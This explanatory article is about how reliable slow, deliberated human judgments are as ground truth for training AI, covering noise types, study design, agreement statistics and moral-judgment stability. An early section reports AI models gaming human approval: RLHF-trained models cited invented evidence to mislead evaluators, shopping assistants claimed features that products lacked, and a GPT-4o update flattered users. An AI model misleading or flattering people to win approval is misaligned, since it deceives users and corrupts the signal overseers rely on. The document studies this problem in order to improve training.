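# Reliability of deliberated human judgments as ground truth for training AI

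## Why slow human verdicts are used as ground truth, and what can vary in them

A deliberated judgment, or slow judgment, is a verdict that someone gives after extended reasoning, research or discussion. AI researchers collect such verdicts and train models to predict them. For example, while running for US president in 2012, Mitt Romney claimed that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but cut it. Most readers have a hunch about this within seconds. Someone who spends an hour on it will search for the old state budgets, decide whether a cut in "government" means spending or staff, read what critics and defenders made of the figures, and settle on true or false. If the same person could forget that hour and repeat it next week with the same claim and sources, they might not reach the same verdict.

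When developers treat the first verdict as ground truth, they train a model to reproduce it and score the model against it. If a second hour of deliberation could easily have led to the opposite verdict, the model has learned partly from chance, and it has not necessarily made a mistake when it disagrees with the recorded verdict.

The Romney example comes from Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the web page of a project that in 2018 reported an early attempt to train models on such verdicts. A fast judgment is a verdict on the same question given in seconds, without research or discussion. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) set the limit at roughly 30 seconds. A person's judgment can change gradually as they spend more time on the question. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans imagined a reader, Alice, who gives Romney's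 claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after five minutes, 25% after nine, and 0% after days of research.

### Why quick approval is not enough

Developers already train models on large numbers of human judgments, most of them made quickly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Raters can reward only what they notice in the time available, so an answer that merely looks right gets as high a rating as one that is right.

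In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In one version of the experiment with reading questions, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. The model had learned, for example, to cite selective or invented evidence for its choice.

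The ratings behind the jump from 41% to 65% in that experiment came from people whom other researchers had told to do their best, with no time limit. The lack of a time limit did not protect the training signal once a model was optimising against an imitation of those ratings, so slow judgment may not solve the problem by itself.

Evaluators sometimes need to see the outcome of a response to judge it well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on satisfaction ratings given straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, partly because the assistants learned to claim features that the products lacked. When evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value both rose. The evaluator in most of these runs was another language model, but a study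 with human users supported the same conclusion.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for an update of its widely used GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

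Newer models still show a gap between what people approve of and what is accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one version of a model to put accuracy above agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, that version still answered 82% of questions correctly, against 60% for the same model without the instruction. People who discussed policy with it or got its feedback on emails found it less respectful and less satisfying, but they were reacting to its manner, not to those test answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise reports that participants rated the quality of flattering replies 9% higher.

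Quick ratings are still useful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties, and that the largest margins often fell where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Fast and slow judgments agree in many cases, such as that a lecture with no sound is useless. The problem is the cases where they differ, because training on quick ratings rewards a model for finding them. Evans argued that optimising for signals that are easy to collect may work well at first but will eventually diverge from what slow judgment would approve.

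Slow judgments take too long to collect for everything. Ought estimated that a single label could take up to five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a million labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year. The hope is to collect a modest number of slow verdicts and train a model to predict the rest, which makes the predictions depend heavily on each verdict collected.

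### Reliability, validity and the modal verdict

Reliability is the degree to which a judgment stays the same when it is repeated, and validity is the degree to which it captures what it is meant to capture. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the example of a bathroom scale that shows five pounds too many every morning. Its readings are reliable but not valid.

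Human verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person without medical training who reads the true statement that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures, and marks it false on two separate occasions. This person would get a perfect score on a test that measured only consistency.

Repeating judgments shows how much they scatter but not whether their average is wrong, and both faults can add equally to total error. Slides hosted by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give total error as bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter around that average. If every estimate is 3.16 points too high, the total error is about 10. It is also about 10 if the estimates average to the true value but scatter around it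 by 3.16 points.

Repetition can reveal the modal verdict, which is the verdict a person or panel would give most often if the same deliberation happened many times. Suppose the reader who spends an hour on Romney's claim would conclude "false" eight times out of ten. "False" is then the modal verdict, but a dataset that records only one attempt has a one-in-five chance of containing the other answer, and nothing in it would show that the label is atypical. A modal verdict can still be mistaken, as the vitamin D case shows.

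### Repeating the judgment with one thing changed

There are three obvious things to change when repeating a judgment: the person, the session, or the procedure.

People who judge the same case independently can disagree even when the procedure is careful. In *Noise in judicial decision-making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) used a Polish exam in which 232 candidates for judicial office each had six and a half hours to sentence one defendant from a court file of more than 100 pages, with their careers at stake. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology's summary, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% actual prison and 5% a fine. Haste or indifference is unlikely to explain that spread.

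Comparing sessions means giving the same person the same case again, after enough time for the first answer to fade. The evidence must also stay the same, or the comparison doesn't test reliability. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their conversations with AI systems immediately and then again after related activity in their browser or email. Across 71 follow-ups, most changes in trust were decreases, which participants said came from checking other sources or revisiting their options. The sample is tiny, but it shows a kind of change that should not count as unreliability, because these people had learned something between ratings.

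The third comparison is between deliberation formats, the procedures by which people reach a verdict, such as private reflection, written feedback or group discussion. One format may push most people's verdicts in the same direction, which is more of a concern here than scatter. A format can also create agreement without making the verdict reliable. Sunstein observed on Big Brains that if the first two speakers in a meeting are confident, the others may keep their doubts to themselves, and a nearly identical group with different first speakers could reach the opposite verdict.

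### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Two raters can disagree for several reasons, which Sunstein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony sorted into types in their 2021 book *Noise*. Level noise is variation in overall severity, with some judges harsher on everyone. Pattern noise is variation in how raters weigh particular cases, so that one judge is hard on burglars and another on thieves. Occasion noise is variation in one person's verdicts on the same case from one session to another. *How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

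An invented example shows how they differ. Two judges each sentence the same thief and the same burglar twice, some months apart. The figures are prison terms in months.

| | Thief, first session | Thief, second session | Burglar, first session | Burglar, second session | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Judge B | 12 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

Judge B is four months harsher on average, which is level noise. Pattern noise appears in how the judges compare the two cases: averaged over sessions, Judge A gives the burglar four months more than the thief, while Judge B treats them alike. Judge A also shows occasion noise, giving the thief five months on one day and seven on another though the file had not changed. With only two sessions per case, some of the apparent pattern noise could be occasion noise that has not averaged out.

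With only the first column, we would see sentences of five and twelve months but could not tell how much of the gap comes from a stern judge, a judge who dislikes thieves, or an unusual morning. The Polish exam has the same limitation because each candidate sentenced one case once. It shows that considered sentences differ a great deal, but it does not show how many candidates would have given the same sentence again.

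The mix of these kinds of noise affects how well a model can predict verdicts. A model that is given the rater's identity can learn from fairly few verdicts that Judge B is harsh, but it needs many more to learn a rater's particular pattern. It cannot predict occasion noise if it sees only the case and the rater's name. In sentencing, pattern noise is the largest of the three, according to the slides from the National Academies. For workplace performance ratings, Sibony estimated in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that about a quarter of a rating reflects the employee's performance and the rest is divided among the different kinds of noise.

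### Questions with an answer, and questions without one

Calling all of this variation noise assumes that it is "unwanted", a word Sibony deliberately included in his definition. He pointed out that when two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. The same applies to judgments of Romney's claim. Once the terms are clear, whether Massachusetts cut its government is a fact that doesn't depend on who checks it. For a checkable question like this, every reversal between sessions and every disagreement between raters implies an error.

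Even when a political claim could in principle be checked against the facts, its ground truth label usually comes from a professional fact-checker. Evans and colleagues noted that such a label is an especially slow judgment by an expert. Some of these labels are wrong, as Evans acknowledged of the project's own data, so a model that disagrees with the fact-checker may be marked wrong when it is right.

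A hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. One is younger and would gain more years of life, while the other has waited longer. Research can settle the survival estimates and the waiting times but not who should get the kidney, so the considered verdict is the standard. Two people who disagree after careful thought may each have reported their own view perfectly, so disagreement between raters doesn't imply that either made a mistake. Disagreement between one person's sessions is still a problem, but of a different kind. If someone chooses the younger patient in March and the older one in April, on the same information, no outside fact can establish which answer was the lapse. The verdict that person gives most often is the natural candidate for what they think. If they split evenly, the right label is probably "undecided".

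*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) makes the same distinction between two statistical models of labelling. In the objective model, labels are noisy measurements; in the subjective model, each label is a valid judgment and the spread reflects real differences among people. Chew and colleagues allow for both by assuming that each rater has a stable personal answer to each item but sometimes gives a different one by mistake. These stable answers are very nearly what *Noise* would call pattern noise. The same variation can therefore be treated as error or as information, and collecting more data cannot settle which unless someone first says what the verdicts are for.

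Chew and colleagues found in real annotations that the apparent source of errors depended on what was treated as the truth. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed their own answers two months later. When the group's consensus was treated as the truth, differences between items explained more of the errors than differences between annotators did. When each annotator's own later review was used instead, differences between annotators explained nearly all of what the statistical model could attribute, and differences between items explained almost nothing. Four annotators are too few for precise estimates.

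Variation in people's judgments can also be unwanted where there is no correct answer, depending on what the judgments are for. No record shows the correct sentence for a burglar, but Kahneman insisted in McKinsey Quarterly that judges should be interchangeable, because a defendant's punishment should not depend on which judge hears the case. A kidney patient could likewise say that a hospital committee's decision should not depend on who is on it. But a researcher who wants to predict what one committee member thinks has no reason to average away the differences between members.

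Validity applies to these questions too. A committee member might misread the file and believe that the younger patient has also waited longer. She may then choose the younger patient every time she is asked, with perfect reliability, but abandon that choice as soon as someone shows her the dates.

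## Designing a study that measures reliability

One study can compare people, sessions and deliberation formats at once. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on considered verdicts about which of two patients should get a kidney. A fairly small study could run like this:

1. Draw 60 cases at random from the kind that the model will have to predict.
2. Recruit 20 people and assign them at random to four groups of five. Two groups reflect in private and two discuss each case.
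3. Ask every person to judge all 60 cases. In the discussion groups, each person writes down a verdict before the discussion and another after it.
4. Bring the same people back some weeks later to judge 30 of the cases again in the same format, disguised and mixed with new ones.
5. Record the time each verdict took and the reasons for it.

At half an hour per case, the first session takes 600 person-hours and the repeats take another 300.

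### Choosing cases, raters and groups

The cases should be a random sample because agreement depends heavily on how hard the cases are. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed and asked crowdworkers to label each one twice, so the agreement rates they found are probably lower than the rates for ordinary texts. Researchers who care about hard cases can add a set of them and report the results separately.

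Every rater judges every case, which statisticians call a crossed design. If one rater saw mostly strong candidates for a transplant and another saw mostly weak ones, we could not tell whether the first rater gave higher ratings out of leniency or because the candidates were stronger.

Each format needs at least two independent groups. If a private group favours the younger patient in 60% of cases and a discussion group does so in 75%, discussion may have changed people's judgments, or the two groups may have contained different people. A second group in each format shows how much groups differ when the format stays the same. Even so, two groups per format will reveal only large effects.

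Medicine has a well-developed model for a reliability study. In the RAND/UCLA method, experts rate how appropriate a procedure is for many kinds of patient. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes a test of the method in which researchers randomly assigned nominated experts to three parallel panels that rated the same cases. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it more favourably than others do, so it would make sense to randomise within each specialty.

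The experts also rate every case twice. They first work alone at home, then meet for a day or two, discuss their disagreements and rate the cases again individually. The ratings from home measure agreement between independent people, and the second ratings show how discussion changed that agreement.

### The gap between sessions

If the second session comes too soon, people remember their answers and look more reliable than they are. If it comes too late, they may have learned something or changed their minds for good reasons. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) used a gap of about two weeks for a personality questionnaire to balance these risks. Abercrombie and colleagues also waited two weeks. They had reviewed 56 language processing papers that reported repeat labels, and most of those that gave the time between labels had repeated the items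 within a single session.

Two weeks between sessions is probably too short for deliberated judgments, because people will remember an hour spent on a patient's file for longer than a tick on a questionnaire. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided Sumerian myths into segments and labelled them, with five weeks to ten months between readings. One to two months seems a sensible starting point. At the end of the second session, researchers can also ask people which cases they recognised and what they answered the first time. Patients in *Cultural translation of the constipation assessment* were asked a similar question when they filled in a questionnaire for the second time. If agreement is much higher on the recognised cases, memory may be inflating the result.

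A longer gap between sessions gives raters more time to learn, which can shift their scores in the same direction. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. They had probably come to read the scale in a similar way, so part of the change was a shift in standards and should not count as random noise. Practice cases before the first session reduce this risk. Raters who do research should also work from archived copies of their sources, so the evidence is the same both times.

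### Disguising the repeats

Raters who recognize a repeated case may try to match their earlier verdict. To prevent this, researchers can change the patients' names and the order of the cases without changing any fact that could affect the verdict.

Even minor rewording can change a person's judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an annotator who gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, though the requests differed mainly in phrasing. They recommend separate tests for exact repeats, rewordings and changes of order. In the kidney study, ten of the 30 repeats could keep their original wording. If people reverse themselves much more often on the other 20, the changes made to disguise those repeats have probably altered the question.

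Researchers can't change the names in a case about a public figure, such as Romney's claim about the government of Massachusetts. They can disguise it only by moving it to a different position, with different cases around it.

### How many cases to repeat

If people would give the same verdict again 80% of the time, a study with 100 independent repeats will usually estimate that rate to within 8 percentage points. With 30 repeats the margin is about 14 points, and with 400 it is about 4.

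The ten people in the private groups supply 300 repeats in total, but these carry less information than 300 independent ones because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, warn about the same problem when vets examine both eyes of a dog. Treating the two eyes as separate animals makes the result look more precise than it is.

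According to guidance quoted in *Test-retest reliability of Common Mental Disorders Questionnaire (CMDQ)*, a retest study should ideally have about 100 participants, though 50 is acceptable. Few projects can manage that when each judgment takes half an hour, but results from only 20 people will describe those 20 better than people in general. A study should also recruit more people than it needs, because many may drop out. Only 49 of the 80 patients in the CMDQ study returned both questionnaires, and only 16 of the 30 annotators who started Abercrombie and colleagues' study finished it.

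### Recording time and reasons

Timestamps show whether people deliberated, and can raise doubts about whether they worked separately. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other had a kappa of 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For tweets labelled more than a day apart, kappa was 0.33 lower. The gap may have arisen because annotators drifted in how they applied the guidelines, but we would also see near-perfect agreement within a minute if they had sat together and compared answers.

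Raters take breaks during long judgments, so the time between submissions is a poor measure of effort. They should start and stop a clock themselves.

Written reasons help researchers tell a misread file from a real change of mind, but asking for them changes the deliberation. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators had to write out the premises and conclusion of each argument, which pushed them to reflect more explicitly on its structure. Every group should therefore get the same request for reasons in both sessions, unless the study is testing written reasons as a format.

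### Measures of agreement

Five measures cover most studies.

| Measure | Formula | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | matching verdicts ÷ all cases | Categories; two raters or two sessions |
| Cohen's kappa | (P − C) ÷ (1 − C) | Categories; two raters or two sessions |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D ÷ E | Categories or scores; any number of raters, even with missing verdicts |
| Intraclass correlation | case variance ÷ (case variance + error variance) | Scores from several raters |
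| Test-retest correlation | covariance of the two sessions ÷ product of their standard deviations | Scores from the same people in two sessions |

In kappa, P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. If both raters say yes half the time, C is 0.5.

In Krippendorff's alpha, D is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same case, and E is the average disagreement between any two verdicts in the whole dataset. For categories, the disagreement is 0 if the two verdicts match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it is the squared difference between them.

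*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) distinguishes two main versions of the intraclass correlation. The consistency version ignores differences in raters' overall severity, so it equals 1 even if one rater scores every patient exactly 20 points higher than another rater does. The absolute-agreement version counts the 20 points as error. Consistency is enough for ranking patients, but absolute agreement matters if everyone above a fixed score gets a kidney.

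A test-retest correlation also does not detect uniform shifts. If everyone scores every case 10 points higher in the second session, the correlation is still perfect, so a report should give the average change alongside it. For yes-or-no verdicts, test-retest agreement is the percentage of cases on which a person gives the same verdict in both sessions, and kappa can correct this figure for chance agreement.

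### Why kappa falls when one verdict is rare

Suppose two doctors independently decide whether each of 200 patients should join the transplant waiting list, and both accept nearly everyone.

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A accepts | 186 | 5 | 191 |
| Doctor A refuses | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 191 | 9 | 200 |

The doctors agree on 190 of the 200 patients, or 95%. But each accepts 95.5% of patients, so they would agree on about 91.4% by chance alone (0.955² + 0.045² = 0.914). Kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or about 0.42. Krippendorff's alpha is also about 0.42. If the doctors had agreed on 95 acceptances and 95 refusals, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.90.

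Kowalska and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on whether the dog was fit to breed in 88% of cases, but kappa was only 0.18 because the vets rarely judged a dog unfit. When the researchers evened out the yes and no judgments by hand without changing the rate of agreement, kappa rose to 0.77.

Some statisticians think kappa is unfair in such situations. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains, two raters may accept most cases because they correctly recognise that most are acceptable, and kappa counts much of the agreement produced by this shared expertise as chance. This is a reasonable objection to calling the doctors unreliable overall.

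For training a model, though, the low kappa is a useful warning. A model that accepted every patient would match either doctor 95.5% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors match each other, without learning anything about refusals. The best remedy is to report agreement on each verdict separately. Agreement on acceptances is twice the number of joint acceptances divided by the total acceptances from both doctors, which gives 372 ÷ 382, or 97%. The same calculation for refusals gives 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. Researchers can also add more borderline patients to the sample, provided they weight the results to match the original mix of patients.

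### Separating occasion noise from stable differences

Suppose that in one session, 70% of a large pool of raters give a kidney to the younger of two patients. Perhaps 70% of the raters would always choose the younger patient and 30% would always choose the older. Or perhaps every rater would choose the younger patient seven times out of ten. In both pools, two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so we couldn't tell which pool we have by recruiting more raters. We could tell by asking the same raters again in a second session, because everyone in the first pool would repeat their verdict, but only 58% in the second pool would.

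The same logic works for scores. Suppose raters use a scale from 0 to 100 to say how strongly they favour the younger patient. We can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + case + rater + case-by-rater + occasion + remainder

The case term is what raters share about a case. The rater term is level noise, a person's general leaning. The case-by-rater term is pattern noise, a person's stable reaction to a particular case. The occasion term is a shift that affects everyone in a session, perhaps after a news story about transplants. The remainder is whatever else changes when one person judges the same case again, such as their mood. Occasion noise combines the occasion and remainder terms.

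If these terms are independent, their variances add up. Suppose the variances are 40 for case, 10 for rater, 25 for case-by-rater, 5 for occasion and 20 for remainder, for a total of 100. In a real study we would have to estimate these variances, which we could do by comparing pairs of scores on the same case. Half the average squared difference between two scores equals the total variance of the terms that differ between them.

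| Pair of scores on the same case | Terms that differ | Half the average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, different sessions | occasion, remainder | 25 |
| Different raters, same session | rater, case-by-rater, remainder | 55 |
| Different raters, different sessions | rater, case-by-rater, occasion, remainder | 60 |

Occasion accounts for 5 (60 minus 55), which leaves 20 of the 25 for the remainder. Stable differences between raters account for 35 (60 minus 25). Comparing the raters' average scores across many cases splits that 35 into 10 for their general leanings and 25 for their reactions to particular cases.

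A single session gives only the total of 55. Subtracting the 10 for general leanings leaves 45, which could be all pattern noise, all remainder or any mixture of the two. The reliability formula in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) combines them in a single term, the person-by-rater interaction "confounded with residual error".

Researchers fit a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates all these variances at once. Yes-or-no verdicts need a version designed for categories. Estimates based on only a few raters or sessions are very rough. In a simulated example from Kishore's *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three language models graded students' writing, and the estimated variance in the models' severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. A study with two sessions has the same problem with the shared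 occasion term, because there is only one shift between sessions to estimate it from.

### Averaging several raters

An average of several raters is more reliable than one rater because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

r_k = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, which we can estimate from the typical correlation between two raters, and r_k is the reliability of the average of k raters. If r is 0.4, the average of five raters has a reliability of 5 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2 ÷ 2.6, or 0.77. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 raters. The formula assumes that the raters judge independently and are about equally good.

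An average rating can be reliable even when the raters agree little with each other. If a single rater's reliability (r) is only 0.1, the average of fifty raters still reaches 0.85. For this reason, Kramer and colleagues criticise the many studies of faces that report Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of the average and rises as researchers add raters. They cite work on attractiveness in which alpha reached 0.95 even though personal taste mattered as much as shared taste. A report should therefore give the reliability of a single rater as well as that of the average.

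Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. The simulated graders in Kishore's example gave extra credit for longer answers, and none of the reliability or agreement figures revealed this bias.

We can use the variances from the kidney example to decide how to spend a fixed budget. For ranking cases, one score from one person has a reliability of 40 ÷ (40 + 25 + 20), or 0.47. With four scores per case, asking four people once each divides both the case-by-rater variance and the remainder by four, which raises the reliability to 0.78. Asking one person four times divides only the remainder, which raises it to 0.57. Adding people is therefore better than repeating scores if we want to know what people in general would conclude.

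If the target is one committee member's own view, her stable reactions to particular cases count as signal. One session then has a reliability of (40 + 25) ÷ (40 + 25 + 20), or 0.76, and four sessions raise it to 0.93. Other people's verdicts would not help measure the reactions unique to her.

### Common design errors

A common error is to report agreement reached after discussion as if people had judged independently. Suppose the five members of a group give the same verdict on 95% of cases after talking, but the majority verdicts of two such groups match on only 70%. The 70% measures how often the procedure gives the same result with different people, while the 95% measures only agreement within a group. A model trained on one group's verdicts would be learning from labels whose reliability is much closer to the 70%. After a discussion, the group counts as one rater, whatever its size,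 so entering its five members into the Spearman–Brown formula as independent raters would greatly overstate the reliability of their verdict.

Researchers often drop contested cases before they compute agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 150 of 200 cases, or 75%. The researchers then remove 40 cases as too ambiguous, and the raters had agreed on only 16 of those. Agreement on the remaining 160 is 84%, though the raters' judgments haven't changed. If the model will face ambiguous cases in use, 75% is the relevant figure. Ghafouri and colleagues object to the same practice in RLHF, where developers often filter out items that annotators disagree about and so lose the genuinely complex ones.

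Dropping inconsistent people has a similar effect. Henry and colleagues removed seven of 423 participants whose two sets of answers barely matched. That hardly matters in such a large sample, but in a study of 20 people, removing even two could change the result a lot. Dropping people can also change the verdicts. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the less consistent annotators tended to rate content as less harmful, and removing them flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Researchers who exclude anyone should set the exclusion rule before they see the data and report the results with and without the excluded people.

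## How often the same person repeats a considered verdict

People who judge the same moral dilemma twice, a week apart, reverse their verdict about one time in seven. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports this figure from the ratings of 288 online participants, nearly all of them British. They read six stories in which someone could save five people by causing the death of one, and rated whether that person should do it, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for neither. Six to eight days later they rated the same stories again, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise.

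| Dilemma | Correlation between sessions | Ratings that changed | Verdicts that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

A reversal here is a change that crosses the midpoint of the scale. The average reversal covered 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. In total, about a quarter of all ratings changed category (for, against or neither).

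The transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals but one of the lowest correlations, probably because most people gave it similar ratings and a correlation depends on differences between people. Kappa falls for much the same reason when one verdict is rare. A comparison of the stability of different questions should therefore include the rate of reversals as well as the correlation.

Only 5% of participants gave the same rating both times on all six dilemmas. While 54% reversed at least one verdict, only about 5% reversed three or more, so removing a few erratic people would not have fixed the inconsistency.

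Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their correlation of 0.66 with those from repeat studies of other moral questionnaires, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and it did not stand out. This suggests that judgments about these dilemmas are not unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas set one moral concern against another. An earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, and an average should be steadier than a single rating.

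### Choosing between kidney patients

AI developers more often ask people to choose between two options than to rate one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this format with pairs of imaginary patients who both needed the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients swapped left to right and their details reordered. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

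In the second study, people stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time when one patient had the clearly stronger claim. On three pairs that divided the participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger version with eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. In each session, participants saw the same six pairs of patients twice. On average, they departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split.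 The 404 were a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, and people who keep coming back may be more careful than those who drop out.

These percentages measure how often people depart from their usual choice, so they are not directly comparable with the 14% of verdicts that reversed in the dilemma study. If someone chooses Patient A on eight occasions out of ten, she departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, but two of her ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time (16 of the 45 possible pairs). A project that records each verdict twice will therefore find that the two answers differ more often than people depart from their usual choice, which they did 6% to 20% of the time.

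Both teams measured how close a call each pair was for each person. They used a standard model of choice in which a person gives every fact a weight:

ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = sum over facts of weight × (A's value − B's value)

P(A) and P(B) are the person's chances of choosing Patient A and Patient B. If the sum is 3, she chooses Patient A about 95% of the time. If it is 0.4, she chooses A only 60% of the time, and will often contradict herself even though her weights have not changed. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices and found in both studies that small sums went with unstable answers. On the divisive pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the correlation between the size of the sum and stability was 0.43.

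A person who is nearly indifferent between two patients may therefore have a stable view that a single forced choice fails to record. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the outcome still matters to the patients. Close calls are also a problem for training a model. They are the most informative about how a person trades one consideration against another, but a single answer is least trustworthy in these cases.

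People's weights may change too. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models fitted to two sessions from the same person made the same prediction about 80% of the time. Even for an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to determine the rule precisely. Roughly half of the apparent instability was therefore an artefact of the method. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real drift, since the models agreed less when the two sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but the error from having few choices should not grow with the gap between sessions.

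### Whether people changed their minds for reasons

A reversal is less worrying if the person thought further and found a good reason for it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by inviting their participants back for a third session, again after six to eight days, and 241 gave usable answers. Between the second and third sessions, 43% of ratings changed and 12% of verdicts reversed, slightly fewer than between the first and second.

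People who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had nearly five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third, compared with people who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong took this as evidence against reasoned change, because they expected a change made for a reason to last.

The result is less decisive than it seems, because high odds of a second reversal do not mean that most people who reversed once went back. If answers varied purely by chance, half of the people who reversed between the first two sessions would switch back in the third. Among people who gave one answer twice and the opposite answer once, the odd answer would be equally likely to fall in any session. An odd answer in the first or second session produces a reversal between the two, but only an odd answer in the second produces a switch back. If every reversal were a lasting change of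 mind, nobody would switch back. The published odds, combined with the overall reversal rates of 14% and 12%, imply that roughly a third did. This estimate is rough because the odds were adjusted for differences between people and dilemmas, and it leaves out moves to the midpoint. It suggests that most reversals were wavering, though some may have been real changes of mind.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether more reflective people changed their judgments more often. They gave participants a questionnaire on open-mindedness, another on enjoyment of difficult thinking, and a set of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Open-mindedness did not predict reversals. People who enjoyed thinking reversed slightly more often and people who did well on the puzzles slightly less often, which is hard to explain by reflectiveness. The questionnaire on enjoyment of thinking was also a poor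 measure in this study, because answers to its five questions were only weakly related to one another.

Nearly half of participants (46.5%) said they had thought about a dilemma or discussed one outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind as a result. The people who reported changing their mind made 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two sessions and 18.8% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else did. Either their reflection had little effect on their ratings or people are bad at remembering whether they changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people's reports about their own thinking are often inaccurate.

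The evidence therefore suggests that reasons are not the main cause of changed verdicts, at least when nobody supplies any. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite other experiments in which people sometimes changed a moral judgment after encountering a strong counterargument. They suggest testing the effect of reasons properly by giving participants arguments against their own verdicts between sessions.

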